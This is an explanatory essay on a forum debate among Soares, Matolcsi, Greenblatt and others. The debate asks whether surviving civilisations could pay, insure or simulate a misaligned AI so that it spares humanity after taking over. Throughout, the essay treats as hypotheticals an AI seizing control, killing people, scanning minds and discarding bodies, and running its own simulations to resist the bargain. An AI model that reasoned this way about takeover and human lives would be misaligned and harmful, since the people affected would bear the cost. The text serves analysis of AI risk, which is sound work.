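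Soares set out the optimistic case before arguing against it. In it, one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, the well-run Earth of Yudkowsky's fiction, and survives, while the rest resemble ours and die. Each surviving civilisation could toss 30 quantum coins, which can land in about a billion ways, to pick one dead civilisation, and then spend a millionth of its resources on it. Soares writes that this would give each dead civilisation one part in a quintillion of a universe, enough to keep it going. With r at 10⁻⁹ and s at 10⁻⁶, the formula r·s gives 10⁻¹⁵, or one part in a quadrillion, which is a thousand times more than Soares's figure.

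On either figure, the survivors could compensate an AI for giving up the Sun's output, which is 10⁻²¹ of the reachable universe, but not for much delay. In an empty universe, a 10⁻¹⁵ share makes up for less than three minutes of delay (own arithmetic).

### Civilisations that never existed

Soares objected to this scheme because the survivors don't know which civilisations died, so they can choose only among ones that seem plausible. He pictured the real branches as thin, wiggly curves scattered over a disc. A believable curve is easy to draw through any point on the disc, but picking only points on the real curves is much harder.

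He also compared the problem to a gas that starts squeezed into the corner of a box. Once it has spread, anyone who knows its pressure and temperature can describe a plausible arrangement of its molecules, but hardly any of those arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Finding the ones that would might require calculating the gas's motion from the beginning. Similarly, the winners might have to simulate a good part of the quantum multiverse from the Big Bang onwards to learn which Earths really existed and lost.

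The extra uncertainty can be counted in bits. If the winners choose from twice as many civilisations as really occur, they have one surplus bit, and half of what they spend goes to AIs that nobody built. With b surplus bits, the AI's condition becomes

r·s·q·v / 2ᵇ ≥ c

One surplus bit therefore weakens the bargain exactly as much as one more even-odds coincidence that a lost Earth would have needed to win. If r is 1, a budget of one millionth runs out at the same points as in the last section, after six bits if the AI gives up 10⁻⁸ and after 49 if it gives up only the Sun's output.

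Soares guessed that winners who devoted the resources of whole stars to the problem would still have 50 or more bits left over, which would divide the payment by at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. He thought 1,000 bits quite likely, which would divide it by about 10³⁰¹ and leave the winners with practically no purchasing power. He also calculated that if one in a billion of our cousin branches survives and 50 bits remain, the survivors can't buy a star, though he allowed that he might have made a mistake. He was right, because everything they owned would be worth about 9 × 10⁻²⁵ of a universe to the AI, which is less than a tenth of a star (own arithmetic).

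Matolcsi could not see how this applied to simulations. If an AI can't tell that it is in one, the simulated world need not match any real world. He imagined God telling two AIs that they are the only two in existence. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and one of them is in a simulation run by aliens. The simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up its simulated one, while the real AI will get nothing for giving up its planet. Neither knows which it is, so Matolcsi expects both to give up their planets, even though the aliens never copied the real AI or its world.

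Soares thought the trick was in what God tells them, which implies that the two AIs are equally real. An AI without that assurance has to estimate how likely the aliens were to simulate it in particular. If the aliens choose from 2ᴺ candidates, each simulation they run has about a one in 2ᴺ chance of being of that AI, and they don't have the resources to simulate and reward anywhere near 2ᴺ AIs.

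Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant about which worlds are real. If evolved life keeps control in half of all branches, and in each of them runs two simulations of an AI takeover, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI should think it two-thirds likely that it is simulated. It then learns that the planet's gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one maker is called Sam Altman. These facts would be equally likely in a real world and in a simulation, so they don't change the probability.

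Another commenter objected that an ideal reasoner prefers the shorter explanation, and that "this branch" is shorter than "this branch, and the simulation that somebody is running at this place inside it". Soares agreed. Matolcsi answered that even a real Earth has to be located in its branch by planet and date, so the two descriptions should be about equally long. He added that the winners could let life evolve on a distant planet and watch it from space until it built an AI, instead of using a computer.

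### What Soares withdrew and what he kept

By then neither expected to persuade the other, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on which of them a panel of judges would favor. While they were settling the terms in private, Soares changed his mind. He reported in the thread that his argument that the winners could not concentrate on real AIs had been "straightforwardly incorrect".

He gave two main reasons. The winners may be very uncertain about which civilisations existed, but their simulations run in real branches with plenty of measure. They could also sample real neighbours by waiting until a local species was about to launch a misaligned AI. AIs should accept the offer if the simulations are convincing, even if the simulated worlds are unlike any real one, because accepting gives AIs as a whole control over more of reality. This holds only if an AI can't use its own values to tell whether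 it is in a simulation.

Because of that last condition, the surplus bits matter less than they seemed to. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips whoever built it, so the winners can offer it something it values without identifying its planet. They need only a fair idea of how common paperclip maximisers are compared with AIs that want other things. Most of the thousand bits would describe details of lost worlds that make no difference to the price. But the less the winners know about an individual AI, the more they have to rely on all AIs of its kind making the same choice, and an AI that doubts they all will would estimate a lower reliability q.

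Soares keeps to a simpler description of the bargain. Aliens could introduce themselves to the AI, buy its makers for one star and give the makers another, instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars if it has left one to its makers. Either way, the aliens lose two stars, the AI gains one, and the makers have one to live by. Soares concludes that the scheme amounts to the AI selling its makers to local aliens, and he expects the results to be weird rather than nice. People who say they would rescue aliens don't usually add "but only if those aliens would have rescued us". That looks more like kindness than a contract, and other buyers may have stranger motives. He concedes that the share of aliens acting under an obligation isn't vanishingly small.

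In a local sale, the AI receives its payment in its own branch, so it has no reason to discount it for distance. It also only needs to store records of people's minds until a buyer arrives. Greenblatt thinks that running those minds later would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, and that most of the resources would go to saving the people in the first place. He also points out that stored minds can be copied, so buyers needn't outbid each other. The sale works only if aliens exist within reach and the AI expects to meet them. Matolcsi would therefore still run simulations, to help people whose AI discovers it has no friendly neighbours.

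One commenter thought Soares had given in too easily, arguing that most of the worlds winners consider plausible do not exist in any branch, even as simulations. A perfect reasoner in a particular world could check whether any winner anywhere would have simulated exactly that world. If none would, it could correctly conclude that it was real and ignore the offer. The commenter admitted that it isn't clear how this applies to a reasoner that can't make such a check. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool in this way, and that winners who relied on fooling one would lose most of their purchasing power. But he thought this hardly mattered because they could still use real local aliens.

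The commenter's argument is strongest against a mature AI with plenty of time to decide, but Matolcsi's terms require the AI to commit while it is still young and cannot survey every branch.

### Insurance between civilisations

If humans who lose can't rely on other humans, they may be able to rely on a larger group of civilisations. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will win could agree to insure one another. Those that won would pay the AIs of those that lost, and would leave out any civilisation that wouldn't have done the same.

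Greenblatt explained this with three planets of equal measure in one universe. The inhabitants of each planet think they have a 50% chance of losing to AI, and would give at most a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. The outcomes are independent. Without an agreement, the inhabitants of each planet have a 50% chance of dying. With one, everybody lives unless all three planets lose, which has a 1 in 8 chance of happening. When one planet loses, there is a 3 in 4 chance that at least one of the other two wins.

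The premium, the share of its resources that a surviving planet has to spend, is low. A survivor spends enough for three quarters of a rescue on average, and for two at most. If sparing people takes 10⁻⁸ of each AI's resources, a survivor spends at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its own, which is one fifty-thousandth of what its people were willing to give.

The 3/4 chance of rescue assumes that the three planets' outcomes are independent. If they always win or lose together, a lost planet has no survivors elsewhere to rescue it, so the chance is zero. Between these extremes, there may be some chance that all the planets share one fate, because alignment is either easy enough for all of them or too hard for any. The table gives a lost planet's chance that somebody survives to rescue it (own arithmetic).

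| Chance that all share one fate | 3 planets | 10 planets | 1,000 planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 49.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding planets soon stops helping because their risks are correlated, just as a town built entirely on one flood plain can't insure itself against floods by signing up more houses.

Soares thinks civilisations like ours are in roughly that position. Much of his expectation of doom comes from worlds where dath ilan could handle the problem but Earth is nowhere near able to. He thinks pooling with aliens who look about as doomed as we do would be little better than pooling with every human history since the last ice age.

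### How high the premiums would be

Greenblatt answered by guessing what share of the members would survive. He asked Soares, who puts the chance of losing at something like 85%, to consider all the civilisations that Soares thinks are about as competent as ours. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of the cases where humanity loses, more than 0.1% of these civilisations should still control their universes, and that Soares ought to accept this as a minimum. Greenblatt himself puts the chance of takeover at about 35% and guessed that around 30% of similar civilisations would survive in the worst tenth of worlds, though he hadn't thought about it carefully.

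Elsewhere in the thread he guessed, without having studied the question, that evolved life as a whole controls about half of all resources, far more than the 1% in his cautious calculation. The table gives the premium that each figure implies if the AI neither doubts the payment nor discounts it for distance (own arithmetic).

| Share of civilisations or measure in the winners' hands | r | Premium if sparing people costs 10⁻⁸ | Premium for a year's delay in an empty universe |
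|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, evolved life (Greenblatt's first guess) | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 30%, similar civilisations in the worst tenth of worlds (Greenblatt) | 0.43 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1%, evolved life (Greenblatt's cautious guess) | 1/99 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1%, similar civilisations in the worst tenth (Greenblatt's floor) | 1/999 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One in a billion, the dath ilan example (Soares) | 10⁻⁹ | ten universes | a fifth of a universe |

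Greenblatt says that 0.1% of universes should easily be enough to bail out the rest. That is true if the winners would give a thousandth of what they have, as in his example of the three planets. If they would give only a millionth, 0.1% is still enough to cover a year's delay in an empty universe, but if sparing people took 10⁻⁸ of the available resources, the winners would have only a tenth of what they needed. A survival rate of one in a billion would be far too low on nearly any terms.

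Soares doubted that the survivors would want such members. He argued that nobody enters a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. The smoker may plead that everyone should honour the deal they would have made before checking their own throats, but the others can correctly reply that they don't smoke. He might still get donations as charity.

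Greenblatt answered that one would want to join the pool at age ten, before taking up smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of coming to own a galaxy. A ten-year-old there could get excellent health insurance by promising a millionth of that fortune, and many would. He said real ten-year-olds don't insure their future incomes because of irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, which is the tendency of people at high risk to be the most eager to buy insurance. Whether a civilisation should still honour such a bargain once it knows it has won is the same dispute as the one about average and inferred ratios.

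Soares also thinks competent civilisations would have better uses for their resources. He expects them to look for moments when their own history could have gone wrong, such as when a small group of rogues nearly launched an AI too early. The civilisation could work out fairly precisely what that AI would have wanted, and offer it a deal to spare their own people in the branches where the rogues succeeded. Each such deal takes fewer resources to arrange than one with an unknown AI on an alien planet, and it saves people the civilisation cares about more. Soares guesses that there are enough of these opportunities to use up the whole insurance budget, leaving nothing for us.

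The pool's surviving members could also bypass the AI and run the lost civilisation as a simulation in their own universe, which would avoid the transaction fees. Soares suggests that if this wouldn't feel like survival to us, a payment in some distant branch may not feel very real to the AI either. The AI might respond by using quantum coin tosses to spare humanity in only a tiny fraction of its branches. Alien insurers also might not know what to ask for. They could secure freedom and a budget of wishes for each human, but Soares thinks many humans would not survive that.

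Greenblatt replied that the pool doesn't depend on tricking anyone more competent. By Soares's own figures, humanity has about a 15% chance of ending up among those who contribute, so it has something to offer. He accused Soares of looking for faults in one scheme, when the question is whether our wiser descendants could find any scheme that works. He argued that keeping people alive takes so few resources that there should be large gains from trade for anyone who cares a great deal about it.

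Another participant added that an aligned AI would make the payment, not the civilisation that built it. That would weaken Soares's objection that competence is too closely tied to reasoning to be ignored. An aligned AI may owe its existence to competent makers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on how close they came to failing. It could know every physical detail of two civilisations' histories and still set aside the facts of computer science that decided which one succeeded, as it might set aside a digit of pi.

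In another version of the pool, members insure each other against living in a small universe. Matolcsi suggested that civilisations with large universes could rescue those with small ones for a trivial share of what they own. But the civilisation in the largest universe has no larger one to rescue it, so once it learns where it stands, it has no selfish reason to pay. Greenblatt thought this version wouldn't quite work anyway, because the price has to depend on measure, and rescues in high-measure places would cost more.

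Towards the end, Soares restated the pool's case in numbers. If one such civilisation in a thousand survives and pays a millionth, and the AI divides this by another thousand to allow for distance, fees and rival offers, humanity might get a trillionth of the universe (r·s·v = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²). That is about what Greenblatt later thought storing human minds might cost, and a twentieth of the cost of a month's delay. Soares still expected the payments to be smaller than this, and expected other buyers' plans for our stored minds to outweigh them.

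Soares and Greenblatt ended not very far apart. Greenblatt agreed that kindness is likelier than insurance to secure human survival. He put the chance that insurance matters at perhaps 35% on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's, provided that kindness hasn't already secured most of what insurance could. The participant who wrote about aligned AIs gave a 30% chance that humanity substantially survives a misaligned AI through some insurance trade, if nothing requiring fewer resources saves it first, and gave 15% to evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which distant agents who reason alike help one another because each takes its own choice as evidence of the others'. None of these figures comes from a calculation.

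### Making failures less alike

If shared failure ruins the pool, its members could try to fail in different ways. A forum post that followed up the debate in May 2025 proposed that each civilisation choose its strategy for handling AI at random. People on Earth might draw a random number on an agreed date. If it fell in the top 5%, everybody would adopt MIRI's very pessimistic approach and follow Yudkowsky and Soares's recommendations, with less arguing and more urgency.

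A small example shows what this could achieve (own arithmetic). Suppose there are two strategies, and the facts of computer science allow only one of them to work. Everyone thinks the popular strategy is 60% likely to work. If all civilisations follow it, there is a 40% chance that they all lose and nobody is left to pay. If a random 5% follow the unpopular strategy instead, they survive when the popular one fails. With r at 1/19, they can then save all the others for a premium of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ if sparing people costs an AI 10⁻⁸. If the popular strategy works, the other 95% survive and can rescue the 5% for far less.

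Randomising lowers the average share of civilisations that keep control from 60% to 59%. In return, it removes the 40% chance that everyone dies with no one to help them. The post accepts that a total utilitarian who counts only happy lives may think this a bad trade. It looks like a very good trade to someone who mainly wants people not to be killed.

The number has to come from a quantum event, or at least from something that differs between branches. If every Earth used the same digits of pi, they would all pick the same strategy. People would also have to carry out a plan that most of them thought mistaken, and doing so would achieve nothing in worlds where no available strategy works. Soares's fear that our whole reference class is nowhere near competent enough concerns such worlds.

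An older thread, *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, discussed randomising as a way for civilisations to avoid a failure that others like them had already suffered. (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens.) One commenter compared the problem to an exam in which students must guess which fruit the examiner is thinking of. If an equally clever student has already failed, she probably said "apple", so the next student should avoid "apple" rather than guess at random. After several failures, the next student should avoid several of the most likely answers.

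That is good advice for a student who knows that others have failed and wants to pass. The members of an insurance pool are like students who all sit the exam at once and need only one pass between them. If they all avoid "apple" and write "pear", they all fail whenever the answer is "plum". They do better to spread their guesses, with some of them still writing "apple".

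## How far the AI discounts the offer

Most of the examples so far have set q and v to 1, which means full trust and no discount for distance. With equal measure on both sides, a budget of one millionth is then worth a hundred times the sparing cost of 10⁻⁸, and the deal still clears as long as q times v is at least one hundredth. With one winner to a hundred losers there is no such margin, and any doubt at all ruins the deal. (Derivations and figures below are own arithmetic unless a named writer supplies them.)

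### Counting simulations or weighing them

If each winning universe runs N simulations of a young AI, there are N·r simulated AIs for every real one. An AI that counts instances of itself treats each as equally likely to be the one it is. If g is what it gains by sparing people when it is simulated, on a scale where the whole real universe is worth 1, it breaks even when

N·r·g = c

For an AI that weighs outcomes by measure, the break-even point is r·s = c. As shown earlier, the two conditions are equivalent if the winners divide a fixed amount of matter among the simulations.

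They differ if the AI wants something the winners can give to every instance using almost no resources. An AI whose goal is for its sensors to report a vast number of paperclips might accept a convincing display. Then g doesn't shrink as N grows, and the winners could outweigh whatever the AI gives up by sparing humans if they run more simulations.

Soares illustrates the difference in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He supposes that humanity survives in a billionth of reality and simulates the AI a trillion times there. N·r is then 1,000, so an AI that counts instances thinks it is 1,000 times as likely to be in a simulation as not. It would give up the whole universe in front of it for any reward it valued at more than a thousandth of a universe. But for an AI that weighs by measure, the trillion simulated AIs have only one universe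 to share in each surviving branch. Even if they got all of it, that would be worth only a billionth of a universe to the AI, and more simulations would not change that.

Soares first thought this refuted the whole proposal, because he had read the proposal as asking the AI to give up its universe. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi asks for one planet, and Soares added a note conceding that the deal could be worthwhile on those terms. He still maintained that the number of simulations makes no difference.

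Soares also thinks the scheme becomes a threat when the winners use it on an AI that counts instances. They would fill the world with copies of the AI whose fate depends on obedience, and he expects sane reasoners to ignore such pressure. Matolcsi denies that he is threatening anyone, since every deal he offers leaves the AI better off. Greenblatt found the case messy and set it aside, though he thought the winners could probably make a deal with an AI that was happy to be simulated if it got at least a millionth of a universe.

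Another commenter objected that people are confused about how to reason when they might be one of many copies, so they settle on something that seems sensible and assume a superintelligence will be confused in exactly the same way. This seems a fair criticism of any plan that needs the AI to count instances, but it does not affect an offer whose value is the same however the AI counts.

Matolcsi still wants the simulations, which take very few extra resources, because he thinks other participants are too confident that the first AI to take over will be an ideal reasoner. It might instead follow causal decision theory, in which case it would consider only the effects of its actions and ignore any reward they don't cause. If the AI is in a simulation, though, sparing people does cause the reward.

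Greenblatt replied that anyone willing to simulate an AI like that could easily exploit it. Many civilisations would compete to do so, and they would outbid one another until nobody could win its concessions with a small offer. Matolcsi accepted that this was likely, but still saw some chance that the AI would think of humanity's descendants first and make its concession to them before considering other simulators.

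### An arms race in simulations

If simulations can sway a young AI, the AI it grows into can run some too. As the "Two can play this game" comment showed, if humans have a tiny chance p of winning and run N simulations when they win, the AI can keep its younger self's suspicion that it is in one of them down to p′ with M simulations of its own, where

M ≈ N·p/p′

In Soares's case, p·N is 1,000. The AI could reduce its younger self's suspicion to one in a thousand with a million simulations, a millionth of the number humans ran. It needs so few because it wins almost everywhere.

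Matolcsi answered that the AI would need more resources for rewards than for running the simulations. To change its younger self's mind, it must offer simulated AIs more for killing people than humans offer for sparing them. He doubts that an AI with linear values would offer more than humans would, since some humans would give far more than one planet to save Earth.

In the model, whether he is right depends on how large the offer is relative to the cost of sparing people, c. A young AI that spares people gains r·s if humans are running its world. If it kills them, it gains c if it is real, plus whatever total t the mature AI gives it in the mature AI's own simulations. Killing wins only if t is at least r·s − c. But the mature AI is trying to protect c, so it has no reason to spend more than that, and it can't profitably outbid any offer worth more than 2c. In the example with equal measure,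 it would have to give 99c to protect c.

This assumes that giving the rewards leaves the AI with less of what it values. A paperclip maximiser that gives a simulated copy ten planets to fill with paperclips loses nothing, since it would have filled them with paperclips anyway. But the gift adds no paperclips to the total, so it shouldn't tempt a young AI that weighs outcomes by measure, though it could tempt one that counts instances.

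An AI that wants only to survive might also find the strategy attractive. Matolcsi's post considers an AI that conquers the universe, simulates its own youth many times, and grants every copy eternal life. He admits he doesn't know how to reason about this. He thinks the strategy might stop such an AI from handing the world to a successor aligned with humans. But he thinks the AI should still leave people alone on Earth, because that takes so few resources and improves its chances if humans are running the simulation.

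### Whether the payment depends on what the AI does

The reliability q measures how much the AI's choice affects whether the winners pay. If the AI thinks they will pay with probability a when it spares people and b when it kills them, q is a − b. Suppose the winners correctly predict an AI's choice 75% of the time, whichever choice it makes. They then pay 75% of the time when it spares people and 25% of the time when it kills them, so q is one half. If the winners only guess, both figures are 50% and q is zero.

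The winners may also decide not to pay anyone. One commenter under Matolcsi's post argued that nobody today can commit the people who will control the future, which makes Matolcsi's argument much weaker. Someone replied that a young AI won't know what those people will decide either, so it will put the chance of payment at 0.5 and still want to take the deal. If the winners' predictions are 99% reliable, q is then 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49, and the payment must be about twice as large as before.

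If winners and losers have equal measure and the offer is worth a hundred times what the AI gives up by sparing humanity, q can fall to 0.01 before the AI has no reason to accept. Winners who were certain to honor the offer would then need to predict correctly only 50.5% of the time. If the same winners had only one hundredth of the losers' measure, they would have to predict perfectly for the same offer to work.

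Either side can fail to predict the other. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same problem in a different bargain, in which humans let a young AI grow up in return for a share of the universe. It compares the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. The purchase makes sense if at least 80% of such cars work. But a salesman who notices that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones will bring out the broken ones.

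Agents that can inspect each other's reasoning avoid this. At MIRI, researchers wrote programs that could inspect one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate or betray. One, FairBot, cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Two mature superintelligences might manage something similar, which would put q close to 1. Humans can't, because they would have to examine a young AI and predict how the superintelligence it becomes will decide.

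Winners with superintelligent help might be able to do that, but the young AI can't read them in return. It has to use some old forum posts and its general knowledge of people to infer what a far more advanced civilisation would do. Matolcsi thinks the AI has already practised a similar task, since in training it had to guess which answers people would reward. Greenblatt adds that humans can make the guess easier by being clear about how they would probably compensate the AI.

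The winners may need to run simulations to make their predictions. Matolcsi puts the chance of this at about 50%. If so, they would have to run at least a few no matter how the AI reasons about being in a simulation.

### When the AI must decide before it can predict

Greenblatt's main worry about q is timing. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and immediately after it, when it may not yet be able to predict distant parties well. If it can't, the winners would know that its actions then had not depended on them, so they would have no reason to compensate it. The AI would know this too, so no trade would happen.

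Suppose winners and losers have equal measure, the AI values distant paperclips in full, and the winners have a millionth of their universe to spend on each of two separate offers. The first offer rewards restraint during the takeover, which lowers the AI's chance of success by one part in ten million. The second rewards leaving people alive on Earth afterwards, which has the usual cost of 10⁻⁸. The AI puts q at one hundredth during the takeover and at one half once it is in control and has had time to think.

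| Stage | c | q | What the whole budget is worth to the AI | Least the AI accepts | Clears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10⁻⁷ | 1/100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | no |
| Afterwards | 10⁻⁸ | 1/2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | yes |

The AI demands 500 times as much for the earlier restraint because it loses ten times as much by holding back and q is fifty times lower. If it could predict as well during the takeover as it can later, it would accept both deals. The example also assumes that the early loss is small. If restraint lowered the AI's chance of success from 50% to 49%, the loss would be 200,000 times higher, and the AI would reject the deal even if it fully trusted the offer.

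The two offers have to be separate, because if the winners rewarded only AIs that had never killed anyone, an AI that had killed people while taking power would gain nothing by sparing the rest. Matolcsi's sliding scale of rewards avoids this. Greenblatt guesses in his notes for Redwood Research that if industrial expansion does not wipe humanity out, the takeover kills about a quarter of all people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. On those numbers, most people would usually still be alive for the later bargain to save.

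He also thinks it fairly plausible that AIs will be able to trade across branches before their industry would otherwise kill people. For example, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, he thinks the AIs could probably have traded some time before they killed anyone. For the takeover itself, he thinks a well-specified binding commitment by humanity might work, because the AI would then have less to predict. But people or aliens in other branches would have to make similar commitments, since they would be the ones providing what the AI is offered.

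The AI might also leave people alive until it could judge the offer, then kill them if the trade fell through, as one commenter under Matolcsi's post suggested. This looks very worthwhile if delay is the only drawback. If the AI sees a 1% chance that living people will later bring it a profit of about a millionth of a universe, keeping them alive is worth about 10⁻⁸ of a universe to it, while a month's delay in an empty universe loses it 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But the AI would lose more than it gained by waiting if living people raised its chance of defeat by one in ten million.

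Another participant replied that most of the burden of keeping humans alive comes before the AI is really smart. The AI could avoid much of that burden, and keep the same chance to sell later, by scanning everybody's brain and killing their bodies, which people obviously don't want.

### What distant matter is worth to the AI

Even an AI that trusted the winners completely might not want what they offered. The deal works only if v is at least c/(r·S·q), which is one hundredth in the example with equal measure and full trust. Soares once divided the payment by a thousand to allow for distance, fees and rival offers together. If v alone were a thousandth, the budget would cover a year's delay in an empty universe five times over, but it would not cover a cost of 10⁻⁸.

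Some AIs would have a v of exactly zero. One that wanted to fill only its own solar system with paperclips would not value paperclips anywhere else. It wouldn't mind losing distant galaxies either, but sparing Earth would take a larger share of the matter it cares about, because Earth has about three millionths of the mass of the Sun. An AI might also have a goal about the particular humans in its own world. Matolcsi worries that such an AI would lose interest once it learned that the people in the winners' simulation were actors or had no inner life.

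Other AIs would accept a substitute at a worse rate. In one of Matolcsi's footnotes, an AI that loves fox-hunting wants ten planets to hunt on. The winners refuse to let it hunt animals that can suffer, so they offer thirty planets stocked with robot foxes, which it finds less authentic but still enjoys. If the AI values these thirty planets as much as ten with real foxes, v is one third. For some AIs, he expects there to be no acceptable substitute.

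Doubt about whether other branches are real also lowers v. One participant in the thread intrinsically cares only about the real world and finds the arguments for caring about merely possible ones unconvincing. If an AI shared this attitude and gave many worlds a 10% chance of being true, its v would be about 0.1. Matolcsi also imagines a more practical AI that could dismiss the whole subject, refusing to give up a planet in front of it for simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI couldn't manage the complicated plot needed to take over, but admits that many shrewd politicians would never take a simulation argument seriously.

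An AI that wants only to survive, or to receive reward, doesn't value planets in another branch, but it does value a promise about its own future if it thinks it may be in a simulation. The counting condition, N·r·g ≥ c, then applies. Under Matolcsi's terms for such an AI, leaving people alone raises its chance of surviving the simulation by at least 25 percentage points, so g is at least a quarter. If sparing people lowers its chance of survival in the real world by one in a million, it should spare them when there are at least four simulated AIs for every million real ones. Winners with a billionth of the losers' measure could arrange that by running 4,000 simulations each, and they would lose little by keeping the AIs running afterwards.

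These are very good terms for humanity, but they depend on the AI having this kind of goal and on nobody else making it a similar promise. Training doesn't settle which kind of goal an AI ends up with, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An AI that behaved perfectly in training might likewise want reward, or paperclips everywhere, or something that exists only in its immediate surroundings. The value it placed on the winners' offer would depend on which of these it wanted.

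### Rival bids and stored minds

Other parties may want the AI to do something else with Earth. Let B be the best rival offer, as the AI values it, after subtracting what the AI would give up to fulfil it. The winners must now beat that profit as well as covering the AI's cost, so the lowest payment it accepts becomes

s = (c + B)/(r·q·v)

In Soares's example, the rival is a staple maximiser in another doomed branch. It offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI turns its last planet into staples. If the two branches have equal measure, B is one planet, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of the reachable universe, which hardly changes the price. The rival also has no reason to prefer Earth to any other planet. If it offered two planets for one everywhere, everything the AI owns would double in value, including the galaxies the AI loses through delay, so c would double.

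A rival that wanted Earth or its people in particular would be a bigger problem. If B were 10⁻⁷, the lowest sufficient offer in the example with equal measure would rise from 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The winners could still offer that much, but winners with a hundredth of the losers' measure could not offer enough. Matolcsi expects such rivals to be rare, because few other AIs want to protect anything in our branch.

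One commenter feared that some older species might have far more to bid with. He supposed that ancient relatives of the crocodile had a 20% chance, counting from the Triassic, of producing descendants who kept control of their AI, while humane civilisations ended up in control of only 0.01% of worlds. The crocodiles' descendants would then have 2,000 times the humans' measure, and could outbid them while giving up a far smaller share of their universe. Matolcsi doubted that they would want to, because some of the humans who control the future may remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families, whereas crows fifty million years ago had no wish for anyone to restrain the primates.

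The AI can copy stored minds, so it can sell them to several buyers and add the payments together. If storage costs it 10⁻¹², ten buyers whose offers are worth 10⁻¹³ each are enough. An AI could also scan people harmlessly, leave them alive on Earth and sell the copies as well, so the winners would not have to outbid anyone. They would have to pay more only if they insisted that nobody else got a copy, which they might well do, since some of the other buyers could have horrible plans.

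A commenter under the Redwood Research notes thinks this makes storage the AI's natural choice, because the AI has to decide before it knows who will bid or whether distant trade is possible at all. The commenter argues that living people on an untouched Earth appeal mainly to a very specific kind of altruist, while stored minds also appeal to buyers who are curious about humans. Some buyers might prefer a pristine copy to people whose civilisation had spent millions of years confined to one planet. The commenter puts the chance that trade saves people from something like death below 1%, setting aside the possibility that the whole analysis is mistaken.

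Greenblatt is much more hopeful. He thinks it about 75% likely that trade would give an AI reason to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. A ten-billionth would cover about six months' delay in an empty universe. His estimate leaves out two of the main doubts by assuming that the AI cares about such trades and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people nearly as bad as killing them, and he expects most bidders for humans to care about what the humans themselves want.

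### Sparing people in some branches only

The AI doesn't have to accept or refuse outright. As noted earlier, it can spare people in only a fraction f of its branches for a proportionally smaller payment. If the winners can't afford to save everyone, the largest fraction they can save is

f = r·S·q·v/c

| Case, with a budget of one millionth | Fraction of lost branches in which people live |
|---|---|
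| One winner to a hundred losers, c = 10⁻⁸, q = 1/2 | one half |
| The takeover stage above, c = 10⁻⁷, q = 1/100 | one tenth |
| One winner to a billion losers, c = 10⁻⁸ | one in ten million |

Partial performance also helps when the two sides disagree about the price. If there is one winner for every nine losers, an AI that insisted on an even split of the surplus would want about 4.5 times the winners' budget. Instead of rejecting the deal, it could take the whole budget and spare people in 22% of its branches.

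Soares suggests that f might be so small that people should count on surviving about as much as someone in a car crash counts on waking up in a rescue simulation. That seems fair for the last row, but a one in two chance of survival is too large to ignore.

Proportional payment also requires winners who value Earth's survival in proportion to the share of the AI's branches where it happens. Some might want only that the lost Earth continue somewhere, and would pay the same whether it survived in all of those branches or in one out of a thousand. Another commenter pointed out that this wish is already met, because Earth survives in the winners' own branches. If these winners paid anyway, an AI that predicted them well would spare people in the smallest fraction of branches that still got it the full payment.
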